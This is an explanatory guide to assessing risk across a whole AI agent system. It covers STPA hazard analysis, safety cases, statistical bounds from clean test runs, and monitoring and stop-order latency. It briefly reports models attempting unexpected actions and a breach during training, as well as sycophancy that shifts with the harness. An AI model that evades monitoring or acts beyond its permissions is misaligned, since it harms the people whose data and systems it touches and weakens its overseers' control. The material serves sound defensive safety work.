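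## How to assess risk for a whole system

Because a model's behaviour depends partly on the prompts and safeguards around it, a risk assessment has to cover the whole system. Suppose a company wants an assistant to maintain its web servers by clearing old logs, installing updates and restarting failed services. The supplier reports that the assistant took no harmful action in 1,000 test runs. The company then has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to work unattended.

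### What to report

How to assess a whole system's risk depends first on what the supplier tested. Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion if a report leaves out any of the following details.

| Detail | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Readers apply the result to newer weights, or to another model that the service sometimes routes requests to |
| Number format and serving stack | A buyer runs compressed weights that refuse different requests from the ones tested |
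| Harness and prompts | Nobody can tell whether the model was careful by itself or because of a reminder in the system prompt |
| Tools | Readers mistake a test of chat answers for a test of commands |
| Permissions and credentials | An agent that had no way to delete anything looks like one that chose not to |
| Network access | Readers can't tell whether the agent had any chance to reach outside systems, or to look up the answers |
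| Time and memory limits | An agent that ran out of time looks harmless |
| Safeguards on or off | Readers credit the model with restraint that came from a filter, or the reverse |
| Tasks and number of runs | "No harmful actions" could describe ten short runs or a million long ones |

The report should also explain how the evaluators recognised a harmful action, for example by checking the server's files after each run.

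People who record a system's configuration by hand will make mistakes, so it is safer for the harness to record it automatically at the start of every run. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) looks for hazards in an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. The hazards include a model call that is never logged and two documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing.

### Finding the hazards

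People can only test for harms they have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, is a systematic way to identify possible harms. It treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when the people and programs controlling a process fail to keep it within limits, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

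Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, begin with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the server assistant, these might be:

- L1: The company or its customers permanently lose data.
- L2: Customers can't use the website.
- L3: Criminals obtain confidential data.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Three hazards follow from these losses:

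- H1: Data that the company needs is missing from the server (L1).
- H2: The website lacks the disc space or services it needs (L2).
- H3: People outside the company can read its passwords (L3).

The list leaves out "the model deletes the wrong file" because that is only one possible cause of H1. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that needed data must stay on the server. A further constraint is that if data does go missing, the company must notice and be able to restore it.

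The next step is to draw who controls what. Commands go down and feedback comes up:

```
administrator
   | tasks, permissions, stop order    ^ reports, alerts
assistant (model and harness)
   | commands                          ^ output, error messages
operating system
   | changes to files and services     ^ disc space, service status
files and services
```

Every controller acts on beliefs about the thing it controls, and the handbook calls these beliefs a process model. The assistant's beliefs about the server come mostly from the text in its input. If that text is wrong or out of date, a sensible command can do harm.

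The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe four ways, which they say cover every case. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give one that is harmful in the circumstances, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The last applies only to actions that have a duration, such as taking a website offline. Each unsafe action leads to requirements for different parts of the system:

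| Unsafe action | Model | Harness | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't delete old logs when the disc is nearly full (H2) | Report when it can't free enough space | Start a clean-up when the disc is 85 per cent full, and alert the administrator if it fails | Keep logs on a separate part of the disc, so that they can't use up the database's space |
| Deletes old logs that the company needs for a court case (H1) | Ask about files that a note marks as needed | Show the number and dates of the files before deleting them | Mark those logs as immutable |
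| Deletes logs before the nightly backup has copied them (H1) | Check the date of the last backup | Reject deletions until the backup program reports success for that day | Take hourly snapshots that the assistant's account can't remove |
| Takes the website offline for repairs and leaves it offline (H2) | Check that the site works before reporting the job as done | End the offline period after 15 minutes unless someone extends it | Run the timer under a separate account, so that it works even if the harness crashes |

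The requirements for the model are the weakest, because nothing guarantees that it will meet them. But they can cover things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a colleague's note in the log folder. The handbook advises keeping an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail in the worst case.

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The assistant might delete logs too early because the backup program's last message, "completed", referred to the previous night's backup. A correct command can also fail to have the intended effect. For example, a deleted log still takes up space while another program has it open, so the harness should measure the free space after a clean-up.

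### From requirements to enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment at the time of a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works as intended.

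The researchers turned their requirements into rules that software outside the model can check. One rule blocks any email containing event details that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Another requires an email to every participant directly after each change to an event. Low-risk sequences of tool calls run automatically, and the user has to confirm only the doubtful ones.

A program then searched through all sequences of steps up to a fixed length in a formal model of the assistant. It quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were absent but none when they were in place, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings under the rules. This is strong evidence about the rules but weaker evidence about a real product, where the protection depends on someone having labelled the data correctly. For example, the rules would not protect a medical appointment that a tool had marked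 as public.

STPA also applies to the people in charge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action it identifies is a stop order that comes too late. This could happen if the safety team sees the problem but needs approval to act, or if the alert is waiting in a queue.

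OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds could carry out 360 commands in that hour. IT Home (IT之家), a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay lies in noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop.

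STPA doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would produce a different list from the same documents, and they declined to rank their hazards because outsiders lack the data. The company in the server example could rank its hazards better, since it can test its own system.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A short one for the server assistant might contain:

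- **Claim.** With this model version, harness, account and list of network addresses, the assistant will permanently destroy needed data no more than once in ten years.
- **Argument.** Permanent loss requires both a wrong deletion and a failed restoration. If there are at most 20 wrong deletions a year, and at most one restoration in 200 fails, the expected number of losses is 20 × 1/200 = 0.1 a year.
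- **Evidence.** Test runs support the first figure and practice restorations support the second. An attempt to delete the backups from the assistant's account shows that the operating system refuses.

The multiplication works only if a wrong deletion doesn't make a failed restoration more likely. If the assistant could reach the backups, one bad command might destroy both copies, and the two figures would be a poor guide to the combined risk. The risk assessment therefore depends on the assistant's permissions as much as on the model.

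Different safety arguments depend on different parts of the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four categories of argument for advanced AI, including that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that the measures controlling it are strong enough to prevent one. Arguing inability requires testing the system with the best available tools and prompts, while arguing control requires testing the actual safeguards.

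Aviation ties its approvals to a stated context too. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The paper reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

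On this evidence, the list of hazards needs at least as much scrutiny as the test scores. But a model's developer doesn't know which servers, tools or backups its customers will have, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do most of the hazard analysis.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Researchers write most of them after development and conclude that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. One published example presents test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

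### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a harmful action, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3 per cent per run. If the supplier's customers make 100,000 runs a day, the result is compatible with as many as 300 harmful actions a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Bringing the bound down to one harmful action a day would take about 300,000 clean runs, and bringing it down to one every ten years would take about 1.1 billion. Testing alone therefore can't support a claim about very rare disasters, which is why the safety case above combines a fairly weak figure for the assistant with a separate figure for the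 backups.

Three assumptions can make even the 0.3 per cent too low.

If the 1,000 runs are 20 repeats of each of 50 tasks, and the task alone determines whether the assistant does harm, there are only 50 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 6 per cent.

*Detection.* If evaluators notice only 80 per cent of harmful actions, the bound becomes 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4 per cent.

*Similar tasks.* Suppose each command has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing harm. A test of 1,000 runs with 20 commands each would show no harm about 82 per cent of the time. But about one in 50 jobs of 2,000 commands would involve harm.

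OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It now advises that tests should match real use in the kind and length of task.

The bound also applies only to the configuration tested. If the administrator gives the assistant a new password the next day, the 1,000 runs provide no evidence of how the assistant will use it.

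### When to assess again

Repeating the whole assessment after every software update would be impractical. The company can instead ask which part of the safety case a change affects:

- A new model version calls for new tests of behaviour and isolation. The monitoring also needs checking, since engineers tuned it to the old model.
- A new tool, credential or network address changes what the assistant can reach, so the company should redo the hazard analysis even if the model is the same.
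- After a change to the harness or its prompts, the company should repeat the behaviour tests.
- A new number format or serving program needs at least a comparison of refusals and tool calls before and after.
- Heavier use leaves the rate per run unchanged but raises the expected number of harmful actions, which may break a claim such as "once in ten years".
- An incident, or evidence of a new capability, may show that the hazard list was incomplete.

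In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of its Astra model with tools after deciding that the model might have critical cyber abilities, Help Net Security reports. Many training and test jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

Replacing a model can itself be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the STPA checklist to data scientists who change the model in a product. They might change it too late or in the wrong order, such as before anyone has updated the monitoring.

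Some risks grow without any change large enough to prompt a review. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same few reviewers have more and more code to check. Each step is reasonable but weakens control. They inferred this pattern from public documents and haven't confirmed that it happens. Still, the possibility is a good reason to review the system at fixed intervals and track simple figures, such as the number and age of permission exceptions.

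### Who has to do the work

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the model poses systemic risk, roughly meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, the provider must also test it adversarially, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

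Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life and repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification. Companies that use these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the results. An assistant that clears logs for an online shop probably isn't high-risk, though one that acts as a safety component in a power grid could be. The Act may therefore not require the shop to assess its whole system, even though only the shop knows the system's permissions and backups.

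Even rules about models refer to the surrounding system. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and to revise them if new integrations increase the risk.

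Developers' system cards give customers part of the information they need to assess risk. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names the configuration in each section. But no card can describe how the model behaves with a customer's own harness and passwords, so the customer has to test that.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that can automatically pause a training run. They don't cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

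By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. Once employees or customers give a model wider access, the model's own conduct and the product's controls matter more. This change in safeguards fits the idea that a safety case holds for a stated configuration. However, the reviewers OpenAI names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

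In published policies, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to widen the use of a model but no named role with authority to narrow it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally, but regulators and customers can't confirm this from the public record.

### Are there too many configurations to test?

A practical objection to all this advice is that the work grows quickly. A system with three model versions, two number formats, four harnesses, three network settings and ten tools that can each be on or off has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 73,728 configurations. Testing each one 1,000 times would take about 74 million runs. Hazard analysis also grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios.

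One approach is to test the worst case, with every tool available, wide permissions and the safeguards off. This works well for capability, because an attacker with more tools can always ignore some of them. It works less well for conduct, because the worst setup can differ between models. In Gringras' experiment, the same harness made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so.

Evaluators can also sample configurations in proportion to how often people use them. If 1,000 such runs cause no harm, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the average rate of harm is below about 0.3 per cent. But the sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing a configuration that accounts for 0.1 per cent of use. If that configuration does harm every time, it would cause 100 harmful actions a day in a system with 100,000 daily runs.

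Monitoring in use covers the configurations that people actually run, including ones that testers did not foresee. OpenAI's system first screens a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other models for investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that it also sends on a random 5 per cent of what the screening lets through, which helps reveal what the screening misses. Suppose 100,000 runs a day pass the screening and reviewers check 5,000. If they recognise every harmful action and find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that the screening misses at most about 60 cases a day. After 30 such days, which is more runs than most developers could afford in a laboratory, that limit falls to about two a day.

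OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has begun. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September 2026 breach that led OpenAI to pause training again, the company's system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion but too slow to prevent a deletion, which takes less than a second. Actions that nobody can undo need a safeguard in place beforehand, such as a read-only disc or a backup that the assistant cannot reach.

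A company can also reduce the number of configurations. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region in which a system is safe and adding a simple, well-tested guard to keep it there, as nuclear plants do with limits on pressure and temperature. Doshi and colleagues similarly favour assistants for one task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. The drawback is that staff can't add a useful tool whenever they like. For the servers, the company could approve three configurations, test those, and set up the harness so that it won't start in any other.
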